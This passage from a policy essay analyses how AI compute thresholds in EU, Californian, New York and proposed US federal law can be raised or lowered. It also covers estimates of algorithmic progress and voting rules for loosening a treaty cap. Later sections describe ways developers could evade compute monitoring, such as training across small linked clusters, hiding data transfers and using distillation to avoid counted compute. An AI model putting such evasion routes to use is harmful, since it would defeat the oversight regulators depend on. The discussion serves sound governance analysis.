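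The bill was unusually clear about what would happen if the agency missed the 2027 deadline for issuing a regulation. The original definition would have continued until the agency issued one. Neither the agency nor the board would have needed more evidence or votes to raise the threshold than to lower it.

The bill was still easier to loosen than to tighten, because it covered a model only if training also cost more than $100 million. The agency could change the number of operations but not the cost. Suppose that 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million in the first year, and that the agency then cut the threshold to 10^25. A model at the new threshold would have cost about $10 million, so the bill still wouldn't have covered it. Raising the threshold to 10^27 would have immediately exempted models trained with between 10^26 and 10^27 operations.

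Falling prices would have loosened the rule further. If the cost of computing halved, a model trained with 10^26 operations would cost $50 million and no longer be covered. The law would then apply only to models above 2 × 10^26 operations, without any official decision to change it. The bill also adjusted the $100 million threshold for general inflation, which would have raised it a little each year. SB 53 avoids this by leaving out training costs.

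The cost condition was meant to reassure startups and universities that the law would never apply to them. But it shows why a drafter who wants a symmetric rule, or a one-way rule in favour of safety, has to check every condition in the definition as well as the clause on amendments.

### When Congress has to approve the change

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in 2025. It would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to join a federal evaluation program and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition of the covered systems, but the new definition would take effect only if Congress approved it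 by joint resolution.

Like an ordinary bill, a joint resolution must pass both houses and needs the president's signature. The Secretary's proposal might get Congress's attention, but it doesn't make the resolution easier to pass. Under the Senate's current rules, ending debate on a contested measure generally takes 60 of 100 senators, so 41 can block either raising or lowering the threshold.

Under the EU's procedure, a new threshold proposed by the Commission takes effect if the Parliament and Council do nothing, whereas under the American bill, one proposed by the Secretary fails if Congress does nothing. The American bill therefore offers better protection against an official who wants to greatly weaken the threshold, but less against algorithmic progress, which makes a fixed number more permissive over time.

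The bill also has a sunset clause, which loosens regulation by default because the evaluation program would end seven years after enactment unless Congress renewed it. Forty-one senators could not raise the threshold from 10^26 to 10^27 by themselves, but they could end the program by blocking its renewal in the seventh year. The bill treats raising and lowering the threshold the same way, but everything else in it is easier to loosen than to tighten.

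### Growth limits in the three bills of late 2026

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three broader proposals that members of Congress had put forward by early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The comparison doesn't mention a compute threshold, a special vote for relaxing a limit, or a sunset clause in any of the bills. The bills rely mainly on officials' judgements about particular models and companies, so what happens by default matters more than the procedure for amending a numerical threshold.

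The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, comes closest to a cap. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a body within the Commerce Department, make companies set and keep to limits on how quickly their models become more capable. CAISI could also require limits on the inputs to development, presumably including compute.

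Under a limit on growth, unlike a limit on size, the largest permitted training run keeps getting bigger unless someone intervenes. Suppose CAISI let companies double the compute of their largest training run once a year, starting from 10^27 FLOP. After three years, the rule would permit 8 × 10^27 FLOP. To hold the level steady, officials would have to cut the permitted growth to zero. The AI Futures Project's nine-month rule similarly delays companies and then lets them continue unless someone intervenes.

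The wording also suggests that companies would specify the bounds themselves and CAISI would decide whether to require them. If CAISI required nothing, there would be no limit on growth. This is the opposite of a default-tightening schedule and an odd choice for a bill whose sponsors don't want companies to write their own rules.

The draft's emergency power favours tightening because it can only be used to restrict, and it would take effect before most of the bill's other measures. The Commerce Secretary could order a halt almost immediately after the bill became law, while most other measures would not take effect for 18 months. Until then, the emergency power would be the main new federal power.

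Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act has the strictest default of the three, because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. If the regulator never made a decision, the model would stay unreleased, unless the bill treated the lack of a decision as approval. A company could still train the model without approval. Hashim and colleagues identify the SAFE AI Act as the first bill to deal directly with the pace of development.

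Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The July 2026 version gave a new Under Secretary of Commerce rulemaking authority that the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) calls "narrow". It set 180-day deadlines for several rules, including the minimum requirements for companies' safety frameworks. Such deadlines help get the first rules written but don't require anyone to update them later.

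All three bills leave stronger state laws in place. Rep. Sara Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). States could go further than Congress but couldn't excuse a company from the federal rules. This is a one-way rule across levels of government, much like the national minimum standards in Miotti's treaty. California doesn't give its cities the same freedom, since SB 53 overrides new local rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

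A federal definition might still lead California to raise its threshold. SB 53 directs the Department of Technology to align its recommendations with any definition in federal law, as far as that fits the statute's purposes. If Congress chose 10^27, the department would have some reason to recommend 10^27 too, even though the federal law didn't require California to change its threshold.

| Law or bill | Who can change the limit | Direction | If the responsible body does nothing |
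|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51(3) | The Commission, unless the Parliament or Council objects | Symmetric | The threshold stays at 10^25 FLOP |
| EU AI Act, Article 7 (uses, not compute) | The Commission, with the same possible objections | Easier to tighten | The list of high-risk uses stays as it is |
| EU AI Act, Article 6(6) to (8) (exemptions for uses) | The Commission, with the same possible objections | Easier to tighten | The exemptions stay as they are |
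| SB 53 | The California Legislature and governor | Symmetric, with advice that follows the frontier | The threshold stays at 10^26 |
| RAISE Act | The New York legislature and governor | Symmetric | The threshold stays at 10^26 |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | A state agency, with a board's approval | Easier to loosen, because of the fixed cost condition | The original 10^26 continues until the first regulation |
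| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Congress and the president | Symmetric on the number; the sunset loosens | The number stays at 10^26, but the program ends after seven years |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | CAISI, for limits on growth | No one-way rule reported for these limits; emergency orders only tighten | No limit on growth |
| MONITOR Act | The regulator, model by model | No one-way rule reported | A model without approval stays unreleased |
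| FRONTIER Act (revised) | The regulator, within its rulemaking power | No one-way rule reported | No binding federal safety standards; state laws continue |

### Legislatures can override their own one-way rules

Clauses that favour tightening bind only the officials who apply them. Article 7 of the EU AI Act limits what the Commission can remove from the list of high-risk uses, but the Parliament and Council can remove any use through ordinary legislation. They legislated this way in July 2026, when the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties.

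An executive order offers even less protection. President Biden's 2023 order on reporting large models told the Secretary of Commerce to regularly update the definition of the models it covered. Until the Secretary did so, the order's initial compute threshold applied, with a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the entire order on his first day back in office.

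A one-way rule meant to survive a change of majority has to be one that ordinary legislation can't override. In California, a ballot initiative can create such a rule, because the Legislature can amend a voter-approved initiative only on the terms it allows. Proposition 24, a privacy law that voters approved in 2020, lets a simple majority of the Legislature amend it as long as the changes further the law's purposes. Lawmakers can strengthen its privacy protections themselves, but they generally have to go back to the voters to weaken them. An initiative that set a compute threshold could use the same clause, which would let the Legislature lower the number but require a statewide vote to raise it.

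## Measurements of how fast a compute threshold goes stale

A council that wants its cap of 10^24 FLOP to stay equally strict has to know how quickly training methods improve, but nobody knows this very well. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. The council could roughly keep up with a factor of 3 by lowering the cap every January, but if the factor is 60, a cap that was correct in January is nearly eight times too high by July.

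### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

The simplest measurement compares how much compute older and newer methods need to reach the same level of performance. In 2012, a program called AlexNet set a record for sorting photographs into categories. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) reports that by 2019, newer methods matched its performance with 97.7 percent less compute. Efficiency therefore rose by a factor of about 44 in seven years, or 1.7 a year.

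For language models, most people start from a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues. They fitted a statistical model to more than 200 published test results from 2012 to 2023 to separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute. They found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) converts the central figure to a 2.83-fold efficiency gain per year, which other authors usually round to 3. The confidence interval corresponds to a gain of about 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold per year.

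*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates a similar rate of algorithmic progress from different data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes about half the time. If, for example, this horizon doubles whenever effective compute quadruples, then a fourfold increase in the horizon over a year means effective compute grew sixteenfold. If developers used only four times as much raw compute, better algorithms must have supplied the other factor of four. With the real data, better algorithms multiply effective compute by about 3.5 a year. Unlike Ho's figure, this one includes post-training, but the assumed relationship between compute and time horizon comes from only two families of models.

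Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on different combinations of public training recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025, then tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12.0 times as efficient over the period, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a combined gain of roughly 44 times, or 1.9 times a year.

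That is lower than Ho's central estimate, but Patel and Han used at most 10^19 FLOP per model, a hundred-thousandth of the 10^24 cap. They suspect careful data selection matters less for large models. They also think model research mainly helped by making bigger training runs possible, which an efficiency figure at small scale doesn't measure.

Scale matters for other methods too. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with made-up numbers in which a design that uses only part of the model for each word might make training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10^25 FLOP. A researcher who tested only small models would hardly notice the improvement.

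*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* goes further, arguing that growth in compute, more than a steady flow of new ideas, may explain most of the measured progress. The compute budgets of notable models have grown about 4.1 times a year, so developers keep reaching scales where existing ideas become useful. If that is right, a treaty that stopped training runs from growing would also slow the progress that makes its cap stale, and a rate of 3 would be too high under the treaty.

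AI could instead make a threshold go stale faster. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that algorithmic progress comes largely from ordinary research and engineering, which AI systems may automate relatively early. A treaty that leaves existing models in use would also leave them available for this research.

### Where the high estimates come from

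*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) directly checks algorithmic progress by grouping models of similar capability and measuring how much less compute the later ones used. The reductions range from 2 to 400 times a year, with a median of about 10. The paper calls this method quite unreliable because there are so few models to compare. Short gaps between releases are a particular problem, because a careless calculation could compound a fivefold saving in one month into a reduction of 5^12, or about 244 million, times a year.

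The figure of 60 comes from Scher (2025), *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*. Aaron Scher, the first author of the institute's treaty draft, estimated how quickly the compute needed to match a new level of capability falls after some model first reaches it. A commenter objected that the result depends heavily on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Their developers are widely believed to have used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could match them with much less compute even without especially efficient methods. The commenter expected that excluding the two models would bring the figure close to the earlier estimates.

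Both rates can be real, but they apply to different questions. The catch-up rate is the right one for European regulators who see a dangerous capability appear in a huge, wasteful model and want to know how soon somebody will reproduce it with less than 10^25 FLOP. Under a ban, nobody who obeys the treaty trains such a model. The ban goes stale as the most efficient methods improve, and that rate is probably closer to 3 than to 60.

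### OpenAI's loss figures

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model that has had no post-training predicts text it hasn't seen. Pachocki wants developers to use this measure in shared safety standards.

Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

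It's tempting to conclude that the yearly efficiency gain has risen from 3 to about 21. That doesn't follow. In the usual scaling laws, loss is the sum of a floor that no model can get below and a remainder that shrinks as effective compute grows:

L = E + k / C^a

Here L is the loss, E is the floor, C is effective compute, and k and a are constants that researchers have to estimate for each kind of text. To turn a fall in loss into a compute multiplier, you have to know how far above the floor you started. Suppose a is 0.15. If the remainder stood at 0.6, a fall of 0.156 would take about 7 times as much effective compute. If it stood at 0.3, the same fall would take about 130 times as much. (These starting points and the exponent are invented, but 0.156 is the real yearly fall.)

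Even a correct multiplier would combine better methods with more raw compute. A cap already limits raw compute, so only better methods make it stale.

The timing may also be unusual. A LessWrong commenter in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, along with several increases in scale. If so, part of the line is steep because OpenAI was catching up, and it should flatten again. This explanation fits the public history well, but it is still a guess about what happened inside OpenAI.

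*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), a commentary on the release, raises doubts about the measurement. Models split text into pieces differently, which can change the score, and OpenAI's test sample is small. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact, which the commentary describes as possible but unlikely.

Loss also misses a great deal of progress. It barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which follows the main training run and rewards the model for succeeding at practice tasks.

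The reverse happened in 2026, when loss broke from its trend but two broad capability indexes did not. To explain the gap, METR researchers hypothesize that models differ in how well they use a longer answer, according to a Swedish news item, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). For now, the loss figures are poor evidence for any particular yearly gain but decent evidence that the pace of pretraining can change abruptly, which is awkward for a treaty that sets a fixed rate.

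### How fast the cap would have to fall

Suppose methods become g times as efficient every year. A cap of T FLOP then permits T × g^t of effective compute after t years. To hold effective compute at its starting level, the council has to divide the cap by the same factor:

T(t) = T0 / g^t

T0 is the starting cap. If T0 is 10^24 and g is 3, the cap should be about 3.3 × 10^23 after one year and 1.1 × 10^23 after two. It reaches 10^22, above which Scher and colleagues' draft requires approval, after about 4.2 years, or about 1.1 years if g is 60.

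A simple timetable might halve the cap every year. After three years, the cap would be one eighth of its original level, but at g = 3 each operation would accomplish 27 times as much. The effective compute allowed under the cap would therefore be 27/8, or about 3.4, times its starting level.

| Yearly gain (g) | Basis | Cap after one year, to hold effective compute constant | Years until the cap reaches 10^22 | Effective compute after three years if the cap halves yearly |
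|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | Patel and Han, small models | 5.3 × 10^23 | 7.2 | 0.9 times the start |
| 3 | Ho and colleagues, rounded | 3.3 × 10^23 | 4.2 | 3.4 times |
| 10 | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, median of the direct check | 10^23 | 2.0 | 125 times |
| 60 | Scher, catch-up progress | 1.7 × 10^22 | 1.1 | 27,000 times |

The same halving schedule is slightly too strict in the first row and almost useless in the last. At the most commonly cited rate, halving the threshold every year still slowly loosens it in effect, so it is hard to call a default-tightening schedule cautious or aggressive without a view about g.

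### A timetable, an index or a test

A fixed timetable's great advantage is that it requires no measurements. Developers can plan for it, and it keeps working when the council is deadlocked. But its errors compound. If the drafters assume an annual gain of 3x and the real gain is 10x, the cap permits 37 times the intended effective compute after three years. If the real gain is 1.9x, the cap permits only about a quarter of the intended amount, making the treaty much stricter without anyone having decided to tighten it.

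An index would lower the cap in line with measured progress, so it could correct both mistakes, but the cap would still lag behind progress between reviews. With one review a year, the cap can be up to 3 times too high just before each review if g is 3, and up to 60 times too high if g is 60. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) recommends that regulators revisit thresholds every three or six months. Quarterly reviews would reduce those errors to 1.3 and 2.8 times, if someone could produce a reliable measurement that often.

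That condition is hard to meet because the answer depends on what officials measure. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by the research group Epoch AI, compared four measures of AI capability. Three showed faster progress from around the time developers introduced reasoning models. The fourth, based on unusual programming tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Whoever chose the index would therefore have some influence over how quickly the cap fell, which would give lobbyists a reason to try to sway the choice.

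Pachocki's proposal avoids part of the problem by limiting loss directly. According to Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, each developer would commit not to cross a common limit on loss and other measurements until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a particular milestone. The proposal would set a series of such limits and require evidence before each one is loosened.

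A loss limit also improves on a FLOP cap because nobody has to vote on a new number when training methods get better. If a new method lets a developer reach the same loss with a third of the compute, the developer hits the limit sooner.

But a loss limit covers only pretraining because, as Anthropic's chief science officer Kaplan points out, loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Lorica explains that Anthropic worries developers would then have a reason to push harder on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and could use the waiting time to find better training methods. Loss is also harder to compare between companies than a count of operations, since it depends on the test text and on how each model divides that text into tokens. An inspector can estimate compute from the chips used and how long they ran, but checking a loss limit would require an agreed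 test and access to the model.

A capability test directly measures what the council cares about. Officials could test models trained just below the cap and lower the cap when one came too close to a dangerous ability. They would need a margin because, as Barnett notes, it may be impossible to show other states that every copy of a dangerous model is gone. If models at the cap would need ten times more effective compute to become dangerous, that margin lasts 2.1 years at g = 3 and less than seven months at g = 60. A test can also miss an ability that appears only when somebody finds the right way to use the model.

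The three methods fail in different circumstances, so a council would do better to combine them. It could adopt a timetable that lowers the threshold at a moderate rate, use an index to correct that rate in either direction, and let a failed capability test trigger an immediate cut. The timetable would then matter most when officials can't agree, and the tests when progress has outrun the timetable.

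### Why a duty threshold may need to rise

All of this assumes the threshold should keep covering the same capabilities. But a fixed duty threshold also covers more and more models, which is a competing problem.

The number of operations a dollar buys grows by a factor of about 1.3 a year as chips improve, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. At that rate, a training run that costs $40 million today would cost about $11 million in five years. Budgets are growing much faster. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, while training costs have grown by a factor of 3.5 a year. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) reports that total compute spending is growing by a factor of 4 a year at Anthropic and 3 at OpenAI.

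GPT-4 was probably the first model to pass 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, in 2023. If every developer's training runs grew fivefold each year, a company whose runs were a tenth the size of the leader's would cross the threshold about 1.4 years after the leader, and a company whose runs were a hundredth the size would cross it after 2.9 years. The threshold would then cover companies that its drafters did not have in mind. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models had already passed 10^24 FLOP, which suggests how many models a threshold can cover once it is well behind the frontier.

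Pilz and colleagues separate two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that more people can afford any given capability, and the performance effect is that everyone gets a more capable model for the same money. The biggest spenders therefore usually discover new capabilities first, and others reproduce them later. A regulator who mainly wants early warning should watch the biggest spenders and can let the threshold rise. A regulator worried about the spread of a known dangerous capability needs to lower it, because every year smaller developers can reproduce that capability with less compute.

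Heim and Koessler list things that might move a threshold, including better defences and changes in the number, skill and willingness of malicious actors. They would let regulators impose precautions based on compute, as long as regulators can later remove any that prove unnecessary.

Better defences sometimes justify a higher limit. If software companies have used strong models to fix most of the flaws that a weaker model could exploit, the weaker model is less dangerous than it was. But this has to be assessed separately for each capability. Pilz and colleagues note that even a very good model for predicting how proteins behave may not find a cure for a toxic agent that somebody designed with a slightly worse one. Progress in cyberdefence would be a poor reason to relax a threshold that exists mainly because of biological weapons.

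*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP and review it periodically. If the threshold is meant to follow the frontier, that tenfold increase would offset about 1.4 years of growth at the current rate.

The right value for a compute threshold depends heavily on its purpose. Suppose a threshold starts at 10^25 FLOP, frontier compute grows 5 times each year, and methods become 3 times as efficient each year. After two years, a threshold that followed the frontier would be 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP. A threshold that kept covering the same capabilities would be 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 225 times lower, and no value between the two would serve both purposes well.

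So a duty threshold should generally rise if it is meant to reveal what the newest models can do, and generally fall if it is meant to make everyone with a dangerous capability take precautions. The threshold for a ban should also fall, unless evidence about safety or defences justifies relaxing it. Lawmakers can protect small companies with a separate condition, such as SB 53's revenue figure, and then lower the compute threshold without covering every startup.

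### How low a cap can go

Lowering the cap helps only while inspectors can still find the training runs it prohibits. The institute's draft leaves sixteen H100 chips unmonitored. These are too slow for a secret run at the current cap, but at g = 3 the equivalent cap falls to 10^23 after 2.1 years, and the chips could exceed that in under three months.

The council could shrink the permitted clusters at the same rate as the cap. Starting from sixteen chips, the limit would fall to a single H100 after two and a half years at g = 3, or eight months at g = 60. Inspectors would then have to look for individual chips. Barnett expects compute-based governance to become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card is ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

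Developers could also train one model across many small clusters linked over the internet. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers, though a competent adversary might hide these transfers. Ansari reports that software can recognise AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic with 95 percent accuracy, but accuracy falls when developers divide the work among several providers. Nobody has systematically tested the software against people trying to fool it.

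Some specialised models have always used too little compute to reach a general cap. Pilz and colleagues estimate that AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, took about 10^20 FLOP to train. Sixteen H100s could do that in under two hours. If such tools turn out to help people make biological weapons, governments will need rules aimed at those tools, because a cap low enough to cover them would also cover a huge amount of harmless computing.

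A cap on training compute also misses improvements that take little training. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training can add as much capability as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, while fine-tuning usually costs about 1 percent as much as the main run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* illustrates this with rough budgets. GPT-4.5 might have cost $200 million in pretraining and $2 million in post-training. With newer post-training techniques, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training could give the same overall performance.

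Barnett writes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents is also growing faster than the stock of computing power, by 4.6 times in a year compared with 2.6 times. If a model below the cap becomes dangerous when it reasons for long enough, lowering the cap on training would not affect the copies that already exist. The council would have to monitor how people use their chips, which is much more intrusive. This would be easier if dangerous amounts of reasoning needed so much compute that only large, monitored clusters could supply it.

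Developers can also get around the compute count through distillation, which trains a small model on the answers of a larger one. The small model inherits abilities that came from the compute used to train the larger model. If the larger model took 5 × 10^25 FLOP and the smaller one took 10^23, a rule that counts only the final training run would put the smaller model at 10^23. Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted budget of $6 million left out the cost of training R1, a stronger model used to help train it.

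They would close this loophole by counting the teacher's training compute, with an exemption for models that are already openly available. The exemption is sensible for a threshold that triggers duties, because a startup can't reconstruct the history of every free model it uses, but it would be a serious mistake in a treaty with a ban. Anyone can download many of the models above 10^24 FLOP, so a developer could use them as teachers without any of the compute used to train them counting towards the cap.

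The council can gain far more time by slowing algorithmic progress than by lowering the cap to keep up with it. If research restrictions cut the yearly gain from 3x to 1.2x, the cap would take about 25 years to reach 10^22 instead of 4.2. Barnett thinks governments would need some such restrictions to restrain AI for more than a few months, but they would be hard to define. If Patel and Han are right that better data has contributed more than better model designs, a ban on research into model designs would miss the larger source of progress, and a ban on better data would affect the everyday work of anyone who collects and filters text.

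## Formal arguments for and against making loosening harder

A council can't be sure how fast its cap is becoming outdated or how dangerous the AI systems just above it are, so it will sometimes make mistakes. Economists and political theorists have formal models of how a group should decide when one mistake is worse than another. Some of these models support a higher bar for loosening a threshold, but in others such a bar can backfire.

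### How confident a council should be before loosening

Let p be the probability that the models a higher cap would allow are safe. C_L is the loss from loosening when they are unsafe, and C_T is the loss from staying tight when they are safe. Raising the cap then has an expected loss of (1 − p) × C_L, and keeping it has an expected loss of p × C_T. Raising it is better when:

p > C_L / (C_L + C_T)

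If C_L is 99 and C_T is 1, the council should be more than 99 percent confident before it raises the cap. At 90 percent confidence, the expected loss would be 9.9 from raising the cap and 0.9 from keeping it. If C_L and C_T were equal, any confidence above 50 percent would be enough.

This formula doesn't depend on the current cap. If the cap is already at the higher level, a council with the same costs should lower it unless the council is more than 99 percent confident that the models allowed under that cap are safe. So if the costs are this lopsided, the council should require strong evidence to loosen the cap but very little to tighten it.

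Nobody can measure these harms. Someone who thinks a mistaken increase could kill everyone will choose a ratio far above 99 to 1, while someone who expects larger models to cure common diseases might choose 3 to 1, which requires 75 percent confidence. The ratio should be much lower for a duty threshold, because a developer above the line is allowed to train either way and the council is only deciding whether somebody checks the model.

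### How many votes that takes

*A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1984) shows how to derive a voting rule from the costs of errors. Suppose a council of fifteen, the size in the *If Anyone Builds It* treaty, votes on whether the larger models are safe. Suppose also that each member judges independently and is right 70 percent of the time, and that safety and danger are equally likely before anyone votes.

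A vote for safety then multiplies the odds of safety by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and a vote for danger divides them by the same amount. With S votes for safety and U for danger, the council should raise the cap when:

(prior odds of safety) × (7/3)^(S − U) > C_L / C_T

If one mistake is 99 times as bad as the other, the odds have to exceed 99 to 1. A 10–5 vote gives odds of 69 to 1, which isn't enough. An 11–4 vote gives 377 to 1, so the council should require 11 votes.

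The required number depends on how accurate the members are as well as on the costs:

| Accuracy of each member | Errors equally costly | Mistaken loosening 9 times worse | 99 times worse | 999 times worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 percent | 8 votes | 11 | 14 | Even 15 is too few |
| 70 percent | 8 | 9 | 11 | 12 |
| 80 percent | 8 | 9 | 10 | 10 |

If members are right 70 percent of the time, making a mistaken increase ten times worse raises the number of votes required by only one or two. If their accuracy falls to 60 percent, the requirement rises by three votes in the 99-to-1 column. At 55 percent, even a unanimous vote would give odds of only about 20 to 1, well short of 99 to 1, so the council would do better to keep the cap regardless of the vote. Better evidence about AI safety would therefore do more to justify a low voting requirement than agreement on exactly how harmful each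 mistake would be.

The number of votes needed also depends on the prior odds. If the models were nine times as likely to be safe as dangerous before anyone voted, 9 votes would be enough. If they were 99 times as likely to be safe, the odds would exactly offset the difference in harm between the two possible mistakes, and a simple majority would be best. After years of harmless use of models just below the cap, the prior odds might well be that high for an increase from 10^24 to 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, but not for an increase to 10^26. A treaty could therefore require more votes for larger increases.

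### Which limit gets the benefit of the doubt

If the higher cap is justified only if at least 11 members vote that it is safe, then five votes that it is dangerous are enough to justify the lower cap, because at most ten members remain to vote that the higher one is safe. The error-cost argument therefore implies that 11 members should be able to raise the cap and five should be able to lower it. Few governments would sign a treaty that let a third of the council cut the cap. A drafter who requires a simple majority for tightening and 11 votes for loosening is compromising between the formula and ordinary ideas about who should govern.

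The argument does not support requiring 11 votes for any change, because that rule protects the existing cap even when it is too loose.

Goodin and List (2003), in *Special Majorities Rationalized*, defend supermajorities when there is good reason to demand more proof for one decision than for its opposite. For example, a criminal jury needs more confidence to convict than to acquit because convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. Without such a reason, they think it's arbitrary to let one option win by default.

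They also prove that no voting rule can simultaneously let a minority block an option, treat the two options alike, and always reach a decision except when the votes are tied. For example, if a council required 11 votes to adopt either the high cap or the low one, an 8–7 vote would adopt neither, and the treaty would still have to say which cap applies.

### The case for a simple majority

A well-known argument for majority rule concerns people's preferences instead of their accuracy. Simple majority rule minimises the chance that a committee member will support a motion that fails or oppose one that passes, if the member doesn't know what anyone will want in future and assumes that members vote independently. Douglas Rae proposed this result, and Taylor (1969) proved it in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*.

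If each of the fifteen members is equally likely to vote yes or no, a member is on the losing side about 40 percent of the time under majority rule, and 47 percent of the time if a motion needs 11 votes. Under the higher requirement, changes the member opposes pass less often, but changes the member wants fail much more often.

The result assumes that both disappointments are equally bad, so someone who thinks a mistaken increase is 99 times worse than the opposite mistake can accept the proof and still reject majority rule for AI. But it is a good reason to use majority rule where the two mistakes are about equally bad, which may be true of many duty thresholds.

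Kenneth May's theorem has the same limitation. Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules* explains that only majority rule meets four conditions on group decisions, including that voters count equally and that the rule treats both outcomes alike. A one-way rule deliberately breaks the condition about outcomes, which is a drawback if the drafters have misjudged which outcome is more dangerous.

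Delay is also harmful. *On the Optimal Majority Rule* models a committee that considers random proposals one at a time until enough members approve one. Requiring unanimity wastes too much time, while a very low requirement lets bad proposals through, so the best requirement balances the two.

### When votes are poor evidence

These calculations assume that members vote independently, but members of an AI council would probably read many of the same reports. If all fifteen follow one safety assessment that is right 70 percent of the time, their unanimous vote gives odds of 7 to 3, the same as a single vote. A higher voting requirement wouldn't help. The council would need a second assessment from people who didn't rely on the first.

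Unanimous agreement can even be a bad sign. Dewan's *When Consensus Acquits* studies the Sanhedrin, an ancient Jewish court that acquitted a defendant if every judge voted to convict. This rule makes sense if a powerful person might have captured the court, because honest judges usually disagree a little, while captured judges all vote as instructed.

Dewan's formula implies that a unanimous vote by the council of fifteen can be weaker evidence of safety than a split vote. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that somebody has captured the whole council and will make every member vote that larger models are safe. Even if the models were safe, honest members with 70 percent accuracy would all vote that way only about 0.5 percent of the time. A unanimous vote therefore gives odds of safety of only about 1.5 to 1, compared with 377 to 1 for a vote of 11 to 4.

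The Sanhedrin's rule against unanimous convictions doesn't imply that a treaty should reject unanimous votes. A lobby that wanted a higher cap would need to win over only 11 of the 15 members and could ignore the other four. Dewan accepts that the rule doesn't suit bodies that are captured through a standing majority.

Members may also have a reason to vote against their own evidence, though not when raising the cap requires 11 votes. Under that rule, a member's vote changes the result only when exactly ten of the other fourteen members vote to raise the cap. Those fourteen votes put the odds of safety at 161 to 1. If the member's own evidence points to danger, the odds fall to 69 to 1, below the required 99 to 1, so the member should vote no. If it points to safety, the odds rise to 377 to 1, and the member should vote yes.

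Now suppose the treaty requires 12 votes. The member's vote matters only when the others split 11 to 3 in favor. In that case, the odds of safety are 377 to 1 even if the member's own evidence points to danger, so the member should vote yes whatever that evidence shows. If everyone reasons this way, the votes no longer reflect the members' evidence. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich (2002) prove more generally, in *Which Voting Rules Elicit Informative Voting?*, that when members share the same goals, always voting according to one's own evidence is rational only if the required majority is the best one.

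Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer applied this reasoning to juries in 1998. They showed that requiring a unanimous verdict can make juries convict more innocent people, because each juror assumes the others have good evidence. By the same logic, an extremely high bar for loosening could cause more thresholds to be loosened by mistake.

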